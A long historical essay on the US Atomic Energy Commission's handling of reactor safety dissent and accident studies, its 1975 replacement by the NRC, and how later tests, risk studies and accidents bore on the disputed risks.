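Hanauer's criticism was at least as far-reaching as Rosen's or Haire's, since he questioned a type of building that the AEC had already licensed. Seniority may have protected him. He had also written only to colleagues, as an idea for discussion, while supporting the agency's position in public. The AEC could easily tolerate that kind of disagreement because nobody outside the agency had to know about it.

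Outsiders did not see the full exchange for almost six years. Hendrie released his note in June 1978 after prodding from Congress, according to a *Washington Star* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (Miller, 1978, *Are Nuclear Plants Safe?*). Officials had withheld key portions of the note from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). After the 2011 Fukushima accident, UCS wrote that it had published the memoranda in October 1972, but the 1978 newspaper account makes that date doubtful.

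## The release of the files and the end of the Commission, 1973–1975

In 1973 the AEC released the papers from Brookhaven's accident study, eight years after the commissioners had decided against publishing it. By the end of January 1975 the AEC no longer existed. The White House and members of Congress also had reasons unconnected with reactor safety for breaking up the agency, so the release had less to do with the breakup than some later accounts suggest.

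### How the 1965 papers came out

Opponents of nuclear power continued to ask for the study after David Pesonen's attempt in 1965, and the AEC continued to refuse. According to Wellock, the AEC also turned down Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, but promised "an entirely new revision" of WASH-740. Early in 1971 it assigned the regulatory staff to estimate the damage and probability of a major accident, with a few people and about $200,000. The staff were busy with licence applications and made no progress. In December, the Joint Committee's staff were still pressing them to proceed.

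Myron Cherry, the lawyer who had questioned AEC witnesses at the emergency cooling hearings, made the demand that succeeded. He threatened to sue for the papers, apparently in the spring of 1973, and the AEC's leaders concluded that they had to release them. Pesonen could not have made the same threat in 1965, because Congress did not pass the Freedom of Information Act until 1966.

Nuclear Monitor instead says that the Union of Concerned Scientists forced publication with a request under that Act. Both accounts may refer to the same demand, because Cherry represented the coalition of citizens' groups for which the Union supplied the technical arguments, and a threat to sue would normally follow a refused request. Where the accounts differ, Wellock's is probably more reliable, since he worked from the agency's records and Nuclear Monitor relied on a 2006 book.

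Brookhaven had never finished its report, so the AEC released a large file of drafts, letters and minutes. In June 1980 Karl Grossman asked the AEC's successor, the NRC, for a copy of "Document 136", an April 1965 letter to Stanley Szawlewicz, the reactor development official who had warned about the coal lobby. The file contained the damage estimates that readers would have seen in a report published in 1965, along with the correspondence of officials who had objected to those estimates.

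The AEC expected the estimate of 45,000 deaths to make headlines and wanted an answer ready. It had already hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of accidents for what became the Reactor Safety Study. Commissioner James Ramey, who in 1965 had persuaded the editors of *Nucleonics* to keep quiet, had not wanted Rasmussen to calculate deaths and damage as well. Once the release looked unavoidable, Wellock writes, the new study "began to look more like a solution than a problem". The commissioners, including Ramey, approved the full study at the end of May 1973.

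In September, almost a year before his draft was published, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that the upper-limit calculations in WASH-740 were "far from reality" and that he expected his own results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. His criticism of the old method was reasonable, but predicting his results made it easier for critics to dismiss the new study as public relations.

Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC from early 1973, called WASH-740, the 1957 report, an "albatross around our necks". Time magazine wrote that the report had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument had. Opponents also complained that the second study had been concealed, and this was still making news after the papers were released.

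On 10 November 1974 the *New York Times* reported on AEC files about the study. The next day Ruth Caplan, who led an environmental group in Oswego, New York, wrote to Manning Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation. By her account, the newspaper had reported that the AEC suppressed the findings because they might have harmed plans for reactors at Nine Mile Point, eight miles from Oswego, and at Oyster Creek in New Jersey. The motives Walker found in the minutes were broader and concerned the indemnity and public opposition in general.

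Two plants already stood at Nine Mile Point, and a utility planned a third. Caplan asked for public hearings in the Oswego area on what the study meant for all three, and wanted the AEC to rescind one plant's licence in the meantime. "We don't want to be sacrificed to the needs of the power industry," she wrote. The AEC had released the papers in Washington more than a year earlier, but Caplan treated the findings as news, so the release had evidently not been enough to inform the people living near the reactors.

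### Dixy Lee Ray and Milton Shaw

Most of the people responsible for the decisions of 1965 had left before the papers came out. Glenn Seaborg resigned as chairman in 1971. His successor, James Schlesinger, an economist from outside the nuclear industry, soon asked Harold Price, the head of the regulatory staff, to resign. In October 1971 Schlesinger told an industry audience not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Walker calls the message unprecedented. But Schlesinger kept Milton Shaw in charge of safety research even after Shaw performed poorly at the emergency cooling hearings in April 1972.

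Ray, a marine biologist, took over when President Nixon moved Schlesinger to the Central Intelligence Agency in January 1973. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, few people inside or outside the AEC took her seriously at first. In mid-May she removed safety research on conventional reactors from Shaw's division and left him with the breeder. Senator Howard Baker had tried to get much the same change a year earlier and failed, but newer members of the Joint Committee helped Ray win the committee's approval.

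Ray said the change was not an attack on Shaw. The trade press reported that Shaw was "absolutely furious" and that safety researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets". Shaw resigned a few weeks later at Ray's request. She put Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the ACRS, in charge of the safety research and said she hoped he would make real changes.

*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* attributes the reorganisation to both new leadership and pressure from the intervenors. The timing suggests the leadership mattered more. The most damaging testimony against Shaw was public by April 1972, but he kept his whole division for another thirteen months, until the AEC had a chairman willing to act on it.

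After the change, a single official could no longer cut research on light-water reactors to pay for the breeder, but the same five commissioners still promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* argued that Ray had therefore not dealt with the main problem, since the commissioners and the Joint Committee had encouraged or tolerated the way Shaw ran safety research.

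### The Energy Reorganization Act

Congress dealt with the dual mandate in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC and divided its work between two new agencies. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons programme, the laboratories and reactor development, along with federal research on coal, solar power and other energy sources. The NRC took over licensing and regulation. It also got its own research office under Kouts, so for the first time the regulators controlled a budget for safety experiments. They still had to pay the other agency's laboratories to do much of the work.

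According to The Spectator (1978), Shaw's testimony at the hearings embarrassed the Nixon administration, which "acted fast" to remove him and dismember the AEC. The order of events does not fit this explanation of the break-up well. The magazine also quoted Shaw as saying of safety warnings, "Sure I withheld them, that's my job", which is much blunter than his answer in the hearing transcript.

| Date | Event |
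|---|---|
| 1971 | The White House and members of Congress propose merging the AEC into a larger energy and resources agency |
| January 1972 | The emergency cooling hearings open |
| April 1972 | Shaw testifies |
| May 1973 | Ray takes light-water safety research away from Shaw |
| June 1973 | Nixon proposes an energy research agency and a separate nuclear regulator |
| October 1973 | Arab oil producers begin an embargo against the United States |
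| October 1974 | President Ford signs the Energy Reorganization Act |
| November 1974 | The *New York Times* reports on the AEC's files |
| January 1975 | The two new agencies begin work |

The administration was considering a merger before the hearings began, and Congress passed the Act two and a half years after Shaw testified. The idea also predated the oil embargo, which made the reorganisation more urgent. In February 1973 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1973) wrote that turning the AEC into a general energy agency was a widely mentioned idea. Its newsletter reported that American oil wells were working at capacity and that imports might rise from 25 per cent of consumption to 55 per cent by 1985, at a cost of $15 billion a year or more.

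Energy policy therefore explains why the government wanted to replace the AEC with a broader energy agency. It explains less well why Congress created a separate regulator, since Congress could have moved the whole AEC into the new agency. The safety disputes probably mattered a good deal in that decision. Wellock writes that the opening of the hearings made the AEC look like a "zealous promoter" of nuclear power, and that even some members of the Joint Committee then became interested in breaking it up. Other disputes had also damaged the AEC's reputation. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court had ruled that the AEC was not doing enough to consider the environmental effects of the plants it licensed.

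The 1965 papers probably had little influence on the Act. They became public at about the time Nixon announced his plan, and the *New York Times* story appeared a month after Ford signed the law. Senator Clinton Anderson and Chet Holifield had called for a separate regulator in 1956, long before either the study or the energy crisis. But by 1974 a president wanted to reorganise the AEC for other reasons, and few people still trusted it to regulate itself.

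### Why the AEC behaved as it did

Critics usually blamed the suppression on the AEC's dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power. Walker agrees that the duty to promote it made the agency receptive to the industry's concerns. The mandate also helps explain why the AEC published an alarming accident study in 1957, when doing so helped win the indemnity, but did not publish one in 1965. Joseph Hendrie's 1972 note about the "end of nuclear power" is more direct evidence of the mandate's influence, because Hendrie was a regulator.

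The mandate cannot be the whole explanation, because it was the same in 1957 as in 1965. The AEC also did not always do what companies wanted. Walker points out that its regulators kept reactors out of large cities, blocked two projects in California over earthquake risks and imposed stricter standards for pressure vessels. He rejects the charge that the agency acted in "meek and heedless complicity" with the industry. These examples suggest that the AEC was more willing to make companies spend money on safety than to tell the public about its doubts.

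Nobody classified the disputed reactor papers, and the reasons officials gave for withholding them were not military. This weakens another explanation, that the AEC inherited its secrecy from the wartime bomb project. Even the ACRS, whose members came from outside the agency, wanted its discussions kept private.

Habit better explains cases in which the AEC had little to gain from silence. *Nuclear Power Plant Risks*, a newspaper column by Ralph Nader from late 1973, described an accident that had shut the San Onofre plant in California on 21 October. The operator told the AEC the same day, but the public learned of it a month later from the *Los Angeles Times*. When the reporter asked why the AEC had kept it secret, contrary to its own regulations, an official replied, "I just don't have an answer for that." Nader was a determined opponent of nuclear power, but the official's answer suggests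 a habit more than a plan. Habit is a much less convincing explanation for Ramey's call to the editors in 1965, which took some effort.

AEC officials seem to have acted more on what they thought the Joint Committee wanted than on its instructions. Ramey, the committee's former staff director, would have had a good idea of what it wanted. The committee did want reactors built quickly. Holifield endorsed the short letter about the Brookhaven study, and senior members protected Shaw in 1972. But Holifield had also asked for the study, and Seaborg showed him the letter only after the commissioners had decided to send it. In 1971 the AEC kept the semiscale results from the committee for months, which would make little sense if the committee had been demanding concealment.

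The evidence of industry pressure is stronger for 1965, because an industry committee suggested the short letter that the AEC eventually sent. But Szawlewicz had objected to the worst-case figures months before that committee saw the drafts. The industry had less influence by December 1973, when the commissioners tightened the emergency cooling rule against most manufacturers' wishes.

The most sympathetic explanation is that AEC officials sincerely believed reactors were safe and did what they could with limited money. Walker takes this explanation seriously, attributing the agency's confidence partly to its mandate and the Joint Committee, but also to "experience, investigation, and deliberation".

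Daniel Ford, who had questioned Shaw at the hearings, was less forgiving in his later book *The Cult of the Atom*. He argued that the AEC approved ever larger reactors in the hope that its scientists would solve the safety problems in time. In a passage quoted in *Nuclear Cover-up*, a review of the book, he wrote that "every bureaucratic tendency" worked against an "admission of incompetence". Ford was a party to the dispute, but his argument explains why the AEC let its experiments on emergency cooling fall years behind, which sincere confidence does not. Officials who were sure that the cooling worked had every reason to finish the experiments that would prove it.

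Tight budgets are only part of the explanation, since Walker also holds the AEC responsible for how it divided its money. The cuts cannot explain why the AEC shelved the Brookhaven study, because it did so two years before they came.

Officials' sincere confidence in reactor safety and their duty to promote nuclear power probably strengthened each other. An official who was sure reactors were safe could believe that withholding a frightening number prevented a misunderstanding. In January 1973 Ramey, one of nuclear power's most committed supporters, was still resisting a study that would estimate possible deaths, telling his colleagues, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

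## What later studies, tests and accidents showed about the disputed risks

The accident study that James Ramey had resisted appeared as a draft in August 1974 and in final form in October 1975. The study and later tests and accidents supported the AEC's critics on some disputes but not others. Core melting proved far more likely than the AEC had said, but emergency cooling worked better than the critics feared. Radiation from accidents has killed far fewer people soon after exposure than Brookhaven's scientists estimated in 1965, though their estimate of property damage no longer seems implausible.

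### Why the AEC wanted new odds

In the early 1970s the AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental statements for new plants because it judged their chance to be about one in 100 million a year. According to Wellock, the Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to justify this with more than judgement.

Manufacturers' figures were even less believable. General Electric put the chance of an accident in which the emergency shutdown system failed at less than one in 400 trillion, which Stephen Hanauer called "nonsense". E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, estimated in 1969 that these systems failed about once in every thousand times they were needed. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed twice in four days, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

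Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan a better estimate. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, NRC, 1975) took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team analysed two plants in detail, a pressurised-water reactor at Surry in Virginia and a boiling-water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

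### How the study combined failures

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If several independent faults must all occur, analysts multiply their probabilities. If any one fault is enough, they add them, which is accurate when the probabilities are small.

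The backup water supply to Surry's steam generators shows why independence matters. Three lines of pumps and valves could supply this water, and workers tested each line every month. The team put the chance that they would leave one line's valves closed afterwards at 1 in 100. It reduced the result to a third because inspectors might notice the mistake. If the three mistakes were independent, the chance of losing all three lines would be

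1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/3 ≈ 1 in 3 million.

But a worker who forgets one set of valves is more likely to forget the next. Allowing for this raised the team's estimate a hundredfold, to about 3 in 100,000. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main water supply fails once a year and that operators have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring any supply in time. The core would then melt through this path in the event tree about 3 times in a million years. The total chance of a core melt is the sum of the chances for all such paths.

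In its November 1974 *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC's regulatory staff cited the valve estimate as an example of excessive pessimism. The staff agreed that the risk from reactors was very low and thought the draft's figure for core melting was "substantially higher than reality". But it called the draft's treatment of earthquakes "too shallow" and said the study team had not justified leaving fire out of its calculations.

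Events soon proved the staff right about fire. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables. Four years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, closed valves blocked the backup water supply for the first eight minutes of the accident. We cannot tell from one case whether 3 in 100,000 was the right number, but leaving the valves closed was clearly a less far-fetched mistake than the staff had suggested.

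### One in 20,000

The final study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, roughly 5,000 times the probability the AEC had earlier assigned to the worst accidents. The result surprised even Rasmussen. He had won the commissioners' approval in May 1973 with a rough estimate of one in a million for a melt with serious health effects, before his team had done much of the fault-tree work.

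The team also found that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the complete break of a large pipe. The AEC and its critics had spent most of the emergency cooling hearings on the large break. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, had already argued in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps.

The team thought a burst pressure vessel, which had worried the ACRS in 1965, was too unlikely to affect the total. No vessel at a commercial power reactor has burst since, perhaps partly because of the better inspection the ACRS had demanded. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that such studies assume vessels cannot fail, although embrittled steel forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close.

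The team calculated that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The worst case in the study was 3,300 early deaths, with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor per year. The executive summary compared these odds with those of plane crashes, dam failures and meteorites. Ramey had asked for such comparisons. The summary gave much less space to cancers that would appear years later. CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, points out that the study's worst case included 45,000 deaths from these cancers over 50 years. Brookhaven's figure of 45,000 came from a different calculation, and the match is a coincidence.

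### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained that the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts, including critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. The group could not tell whether the estimate for core melting was too high or too low, but were "certain that the error bands are understated". They blamed poor data, wrong statistical methods and inadequate treatment of failures with a common cause. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not review them properly.

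One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below "the limit set by experience". The 1965 estimate of at most 1 in 500 was such a limit. Fault trees can produce a smaller number, but confidence in it depends on whether the analysts have thought of every important way a reactor could fail.

When the Reactor Safety Study came out, the NRC called it "soundly based and impressive." In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and said its figure for overall risk was unreliable.

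The operating record now allows a rough check. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, and one light-water core has melted. If the true chance were 1 in 20,000 a year, the probability of at least one melt in that time would be

1 − e^(−5,000/20,000) ≈ 22 per cent.

At one in 100 million, the chance would be 0.005 per cent. A single accident is very strong evidence against the AEC's figure, but it cannot confirm Rasmussen's, and reactors have changed a good deal since 1975. In a history published by the NRC, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, Bartel (2016) reports that a 1990 study using 15 more years of data found plants safer than Rasmussen had.

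### Whether emergency cooling worked

LOFT, the test reactor in Idaho, ran its first nuclear loss-of-coolant experiment in December 1978, about ten years later than the AEC had planned. The operators simulated a complete break in one of the large pipes that carry water back to the reactor. The table shows the results of three such tests. The 1973 rule limited cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C).

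| Test | Main coolant pumps | Highest cladding temperature measured | Computer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2, December 1978 | Kept running | About 960°F (516°C) | Too high |
| L2-3, May 1979 | Kept running | About 1,190°F (641°C) | Too high |
| L2-5, June 1982 | Stopped within a second | About 1,480°F (805°C) | Close |

In the first two tests, water rewetted the whole core within about eight seconds of the break, before the emergency water had taken effect. The rewetting, which the codes had not predicted, removed about 40 per cent of the heat stored in the fuel. According to *RELAP4/MOD6 predictions comparisons with LOFT LOCE L2-2 data*, the code for the first test probably overestimated how fast water left through the break, and so miscalculated the flow through the core.

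A power station might not behave in the same way, because LOFT was small and the temperature sensors on its fuel rods might have helped to cool them. Leach and Linebarger concluded from calculations in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* that a large reactor would probably rewet too. The 1982 test was harsher because the researchers stopped the pumps almost at once and delayed the emergency water, as a power cut would. The cladding became hotter but stayed about 700°F below the limit, and no fuel rod burst. The sensors had only a minor effect. Water also refilled the core faster than the code had predicted, which was reassuring because George Brockett had warned in 1971 that steam might hold the water back.

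Full-scale tests also made the original semiscale result look less alarming. In the 1980s, researchers in Mannheim, West Germany, built a full-size model of a reactor vessel without nuclear fuel. They found that escaping steam would carry less emergency water out through the break than tests on small models had indicated.

In 1988 the NRC changed the cooling rule in response to this research. Companies could replace the required pessimistic assumptions with a realistic, or "best-estimate", calculation if they worked out its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The limits did not change. Many companies later used the margin these calculations revealed to run their reactors at higher power.

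The tests contradict the Union of Concerned Scientists' July 1971 claim that emergency cooling was "likely to fail". But they support Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar's criticism of the computer codes. The codes missed one of the most important events in the first two LOFT tests, and only the tests showed that the error was on the safe side.

None of this evidence existed in June 1971, when Harold Price said he was confident that emergency cooling would work. The AEC had only a failed test on a crude model and computer codes that some of its own specialists distrusted. This justified a cautious temporary rule, but not Price's confidence. In 1975, according to Physics Today, an American Physical Society group was still calling for a "greatly expanded" research programme to reduce the remaining uncertainties.

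In 2008 the NRC's research office reported that fuel cladding absorbs hydrogen during long use and can then become brittle before it reaches the oxidation limit set in 1973. The Oak Ridge scientists had been right to press for more than a temperature limit, but the stricter rule they helped bring about did not cover this case.

### Melted cores and containments

The Fermi plant near Detroit, the subject of the ACRS's 1956 letter, had the first core melt at an American power station. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident did not involve the instability that had worried the committee, and the melted fuel did not restart the chain reaction. But it bore out Harvey Brooks, who had also written that new machines always produce surprises.

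At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced its flow, and about half the core melted. The hearings of 1972–73 had dealt at length with whether emergency water would reach the core, but had hardly considered that operators might reduce the flow. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important, though Bartel notes that it had not identified this particular sequence. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting these findings.

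The accident also tested the "China syndrome". Molten fuel collected at the bottom of the reactor vessel but did not melt through it, because the operators had restored the water. Hydrogen burned inside the containment, a large dry building, but the building survived. The outcome was less alarming than the one the Ergen task force described in 1967, but the task force had considered a core that remained without cooling.

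Fukushima Daiichi in Japan came closer to that case. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then disabled most of its backup power. Three cores melted, fuel went through the bottom of the reactor vessels, and all three containments leaked. The fuel does not appear to have melted through the foundations. David Okrent and his colleagues on the ACRS had been right in 1966 that a melted core and a failed containment were not independent events.

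The three Fukushima reactors had General Electric pressure-suppression containments, the type Hanauer had wanted to stop approving, partly because of hydrogen. During the accident, steam and hydrogen raised the pressure beyond what the containments could hold, and hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded. It did not explode inside the containments, which the operators had filled with nitrogen, and the stuck valves Hanauer described did not cause the accident. A larger containment would probably have given the operators more time, but it might not have held through days without cooling.

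The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, is useful mainly as evidence of the effects of a very large radioactive release. It has little bearing on these disputes because the reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons, could surge in power as its cooling water boiled away, and had no containment of the American kind.

### How bad an accident could be

After 1975 the NRC commissioned further estimates of the consequences of reactor accidents. In 1982 it released results from CRAC-2, a study by Sandia National Laboratories. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC did so under pressure from a congressman and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Thirty years later the NRC published the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which simulated accidents in detail at Surry and Peach Bottom, the two sites Rasmussen had chosen.

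| Estimate | What the analysts calculated | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The 1965 update | The worst accident that nobody could show to be impossible | Up to 45,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | A wide range of accidents, each with a probability | Up to 3,300 |
| CRAC-2, 1982 | A large, fast release at each American site, in many kinds of weather | About 100,000 at the worst site |
| SOARCA, 2012 | The more likely severe accidents at two plants | Essentially none |

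The estimates depend heavily on how much radioactivity escapes, how soon, and where the wind takes it, so they did not simply fall as knowledge improved. Rasmussen's team calculated that bad weather and a large nearby population could make an accident 100 to 1,000 times worse, but that such an accident was less likely by a similar factor. Brookhaven assumed a large hole in the containment. In SOARCA's simulations, the containment usually held for many hours, much of the radioactive material settled inside the plant, and most residents had left before the rest escaped.

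William Cottrell of Oak Ridge argued in 1964 that Brookhaven was exaggerating how much radioactive material an accident would release. The accident at Three Mile Island supported his view, since almost all of the radioactive iodine stayed in the water and the buildings. At Chernobyl, about 30 workers and firefighters died within months from the explosion or from radiation sickness, but no local residents did. Nobody died of radiation sickness at Fukushima. Cancer deaths from Chernobyl are harder to count. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected about 4,000 such deaths among the most exposed people, and other estimates are higher.

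Brookhaven's estimates of land and property damage have held up better. Fallout from Chernobyl contaminated about 150,000 square kilometres of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine at levels those countries officially recognised as contamination. Brookhaven's highest estimate was 100,000, though probably for a different level of contamination. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant at roughly $120 billion. Brookhaven's estimate of $17 billion is about $130 billion in 2016 dollars. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, where Brookhaven had assumed one, but the wind blew most of the radioactivity out to sea.

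SOARCA's results are good evidence that 45,000 early deaths would be extremely unlikely. However, SOARCA considered one reactor at a time and left out the rarest accidents. It also cannot replace the $17 billion figure, because it did not estimate the cost of contaminated land. The 1965 study was meant to help Congress decide how much insurance an accident might require, and for that purpose property damage mattered at least as much as deaths.

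## Dissent under a separate nuclear regulator, 1975–2026

The NRC began work in January 1975 with no duty to promote nuclear power, but it still withheld bad news. This suggests that promoting nuclear power was not the AEC's only reason for withholding such news. NRC employees did gain formal ways to object that the AEC's staff never had.

### Resignations and the Kemeny Commission

On 13 January 1976 Robert Pollard, an electrical engineer who coordinated the NRC's licensing review of Indian Point 3, handed in his resignation. The NRC's chairman, William Anders, learned of it minutes later from Mike Wallace of CBS, who was interviewing him on film. Pollard said that poorly designed safeguards made the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen", according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. He also claimed that managers disregarded individual staff members' views. Pollard's *Report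 on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (1976) set out his technical complaints, including one about how plants seal off pipes in an accident.

A week after the resignation, the NRC (1976) replied in a press release that other technical staff had already examined and resolved every issue Pollard had raised so far. But it also told its inspector to look into how employees' concerns reached senior managers. Charles Luce, the chairman of Consolidated Edison, answered that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. This was weak evidence because, by the method the AEC's contractor used in 1965, twelve years without a catastrophe show only that the chance of one is probably below about 1 in 4 a year.

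Three General Electric engineers, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, resigned a few weeks later to campaign for a California ballot measure that would curb new reactors. Minor told reporters that the Browns Ferry fire had shaken him. According to Time, the company insisted that the men had never raised "any broad concern" with management, and some scientists suspected that the timing was political. All three belonged to a group called the Creative Initiative Foundation, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. None of them worked for the NRC, so their case is little evidence of how the agency treated dissent.

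A more authoritative criticism came in October 1979 from the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. It found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's regulation, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. This is unsurprising because the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. The NRC's chairman at the time of the accident, Joseph Hendrie, had opposed a ban on pressure-suppression containments in 1972, partly because he thought it might end nuclear power.

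### How a Differing Professional Opinion works

The NRC eventually set up several channels for staff who disagree. Under its open door policy, an employee can take a concern to any manager. Someone who objects to a draft can file a "non-concurrence" before the agency settles its position. Once the position is official, the employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), the most formal of the three.

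The rules that the NRC (2023) issued for DPOs normally require an employee to try informal discussion first. A case then goes through these steps:

1. The employee submits a form that identifies the official position, explains the disagreement and describes what could happen if the agency does not change course. The employee can suggest members for the review panel.
2. A programme manager checks within about ten business days that the case qualifies, and may try to arrange a quick settlement. If the employee accepts one and withdraws, the case ends there.
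3. A panel of NRC experts who did not work on the disputed issue reviews the case and makes recommendations.
4. A senior manager, usually the head of an NRC office or region, makes the decision and explains it in writing. The target is 135 business days from filing.
5. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The target for an appeal is another 77 business days.

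A case that uses all the time allowed takes about ten months. Contractors can file but cannot appeal, which is a significant gap given how much safety research they do. The programme does not accept fully anonymous cases, but an employee can have a manager file on their behalf without naming them to anyone else. While a case is open, only people who need its documents can see them. The employee can ask for the documents to be released after it closes.

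Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar had no such system in 1971. They could write to Stephen Hanauer's task force, but nobody had to give them an independent review or a reasoned answer. The NRC's rules also let employees discuss an open case with the ACRS, even at a public meeting, if they coordinate with their managers. The system's main limitation is that the panel only advises a manager, who makes the decision.

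It is hard to establish how often a differing professional opinion (DPO) changes a decision. Lochbaum (2018) estimates in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that employees file fewer than a dozen a year. Some cases end in a settlement, and others remain unpublished. Even a reliable success rate would be hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that managers ignore good objections or that most of the original decisions were sound.

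### What the staff said about reprisal

In January 2018 the NRC circulated an internal study of whether employees feared reprisal for raising safety concerns. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, requested a copy, and the agency released it that June, partly redacted, in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (NRC, 2018). The study reported large improvements since the 1990s, but little change after 2009 on the first two questions below.

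| Share of staff who agreed | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

In a 1994 survey, some employees called filing a differing professional opinion (DPO) or its less formal equivalent "suicidal to your career". In 2015 about a third of employees still thought that using the formal channels harmed a career, and about half did not know. Some 15 per cent said they would not use them, and 82 per cent of that group, or roughly one employee in eight overall, gave fear of the consequences as the reason.

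Fear of reprisal does not prove that managers punished anyone, and the study found that the data did not "conclusively identify that reprisal is pervasive". But in 2010 the NRC's inspector general had confirmed that several employees received lower performance ratings immediately after filing non-concurrences. The inspector general could not show that the filings caused the lower ratings. The timing of Rosen's transfer in 1972 was also suspicious, but nobody proved the motive.

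Lochbaum obtained an uncensored copy of one page. It showed that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of DPO filers reported some negative consequence, though he conceded that "everyone" might have been one person. The NRC said it had hidden the page to protect the filers' anonymity, a reason he considered bogus because the survey was anonymous. But the reason had more merit than he allowed, because some filers' names were public and a unanimous result reveals what each respondent said. His stronger point was that the NRC intervened at nuclear plants where smaller groups of workers were afraid to speak.

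### The dam above Oconee

The Oconee plant in South Carolina has three reactors and stands eleven miles downstream from the Jocassee Dam. When the AEC licensed the plant in the early 1970s, it did not require protection against the dam's failure. In 1983 the owner, Duke Energy, calculated that such a failure would flood the site to 4.7 feet. It then built a five-foot wall around a building with backup equipment for cooling the reactors. In 1992 Duke did a study at the regulators' request and estimated that the flood could be much deeper, up to 16.8 feet according to HuffPost.

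In 2008 Duke gave the NRC a timetable for the worst case, in which the dam collapsed suddenly and completely. Water would reach the plant in about five hours and go over the wall. Core damage would follow eight or nine hours after the dam broke, and the containments would fail after about 59 to 68 hours. Duke considered this unrealistic because a dam would almost certainly give way more slowly. The NRC told Duke in 2009 that failure of the dam was "a credible event" and that the company had not shown that the reactors were adequately protected.

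They also disagreed about the odds. In 2010 the NRC estimated that a large rock-fill dam like Jocassee had about a 1 in 3,600 chance of failing in any year. Over the 22 years left on Oconee's licences in 2012, the chance would be

1 − (1 − 1/3,600)^22 ≈ 0.6 per cent, or about 1 in 164.

Duke said an updated analysis made it a one-in-a-million-years event. The gap resembles the one in 1965 between an estimate based on operating records and one based on engineering judgement. An average for similar dams may overstate the risk for a well-built one, but Duke's earlier calculations had left out earthquakes and extreme rain.

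After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an NRC team led by the engineer Richard Perkins finished a report on dams upstream of nuclear plants across the country. The team concluded that these dams posed "a larger than expected risk". The NRC published a heavily censored version in March 2012 and said the report "did not identify any immediate safety concerns". The censored passages included the 2009 letter, the estimated odds and Duke's timetable.

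In September 2012 Perkins complained to the NRC's inspector general that the staff might have made the cuts "because it will embarrass the agency". HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* reported that the NRC had argued that the report contained commercial secrets and that releasing it could endanger someone's life. A spokesman said the NRC had coordinated the cuts with the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. A second NRC engineer, who asked not to be named, said Homeland Security had approved publication in full.

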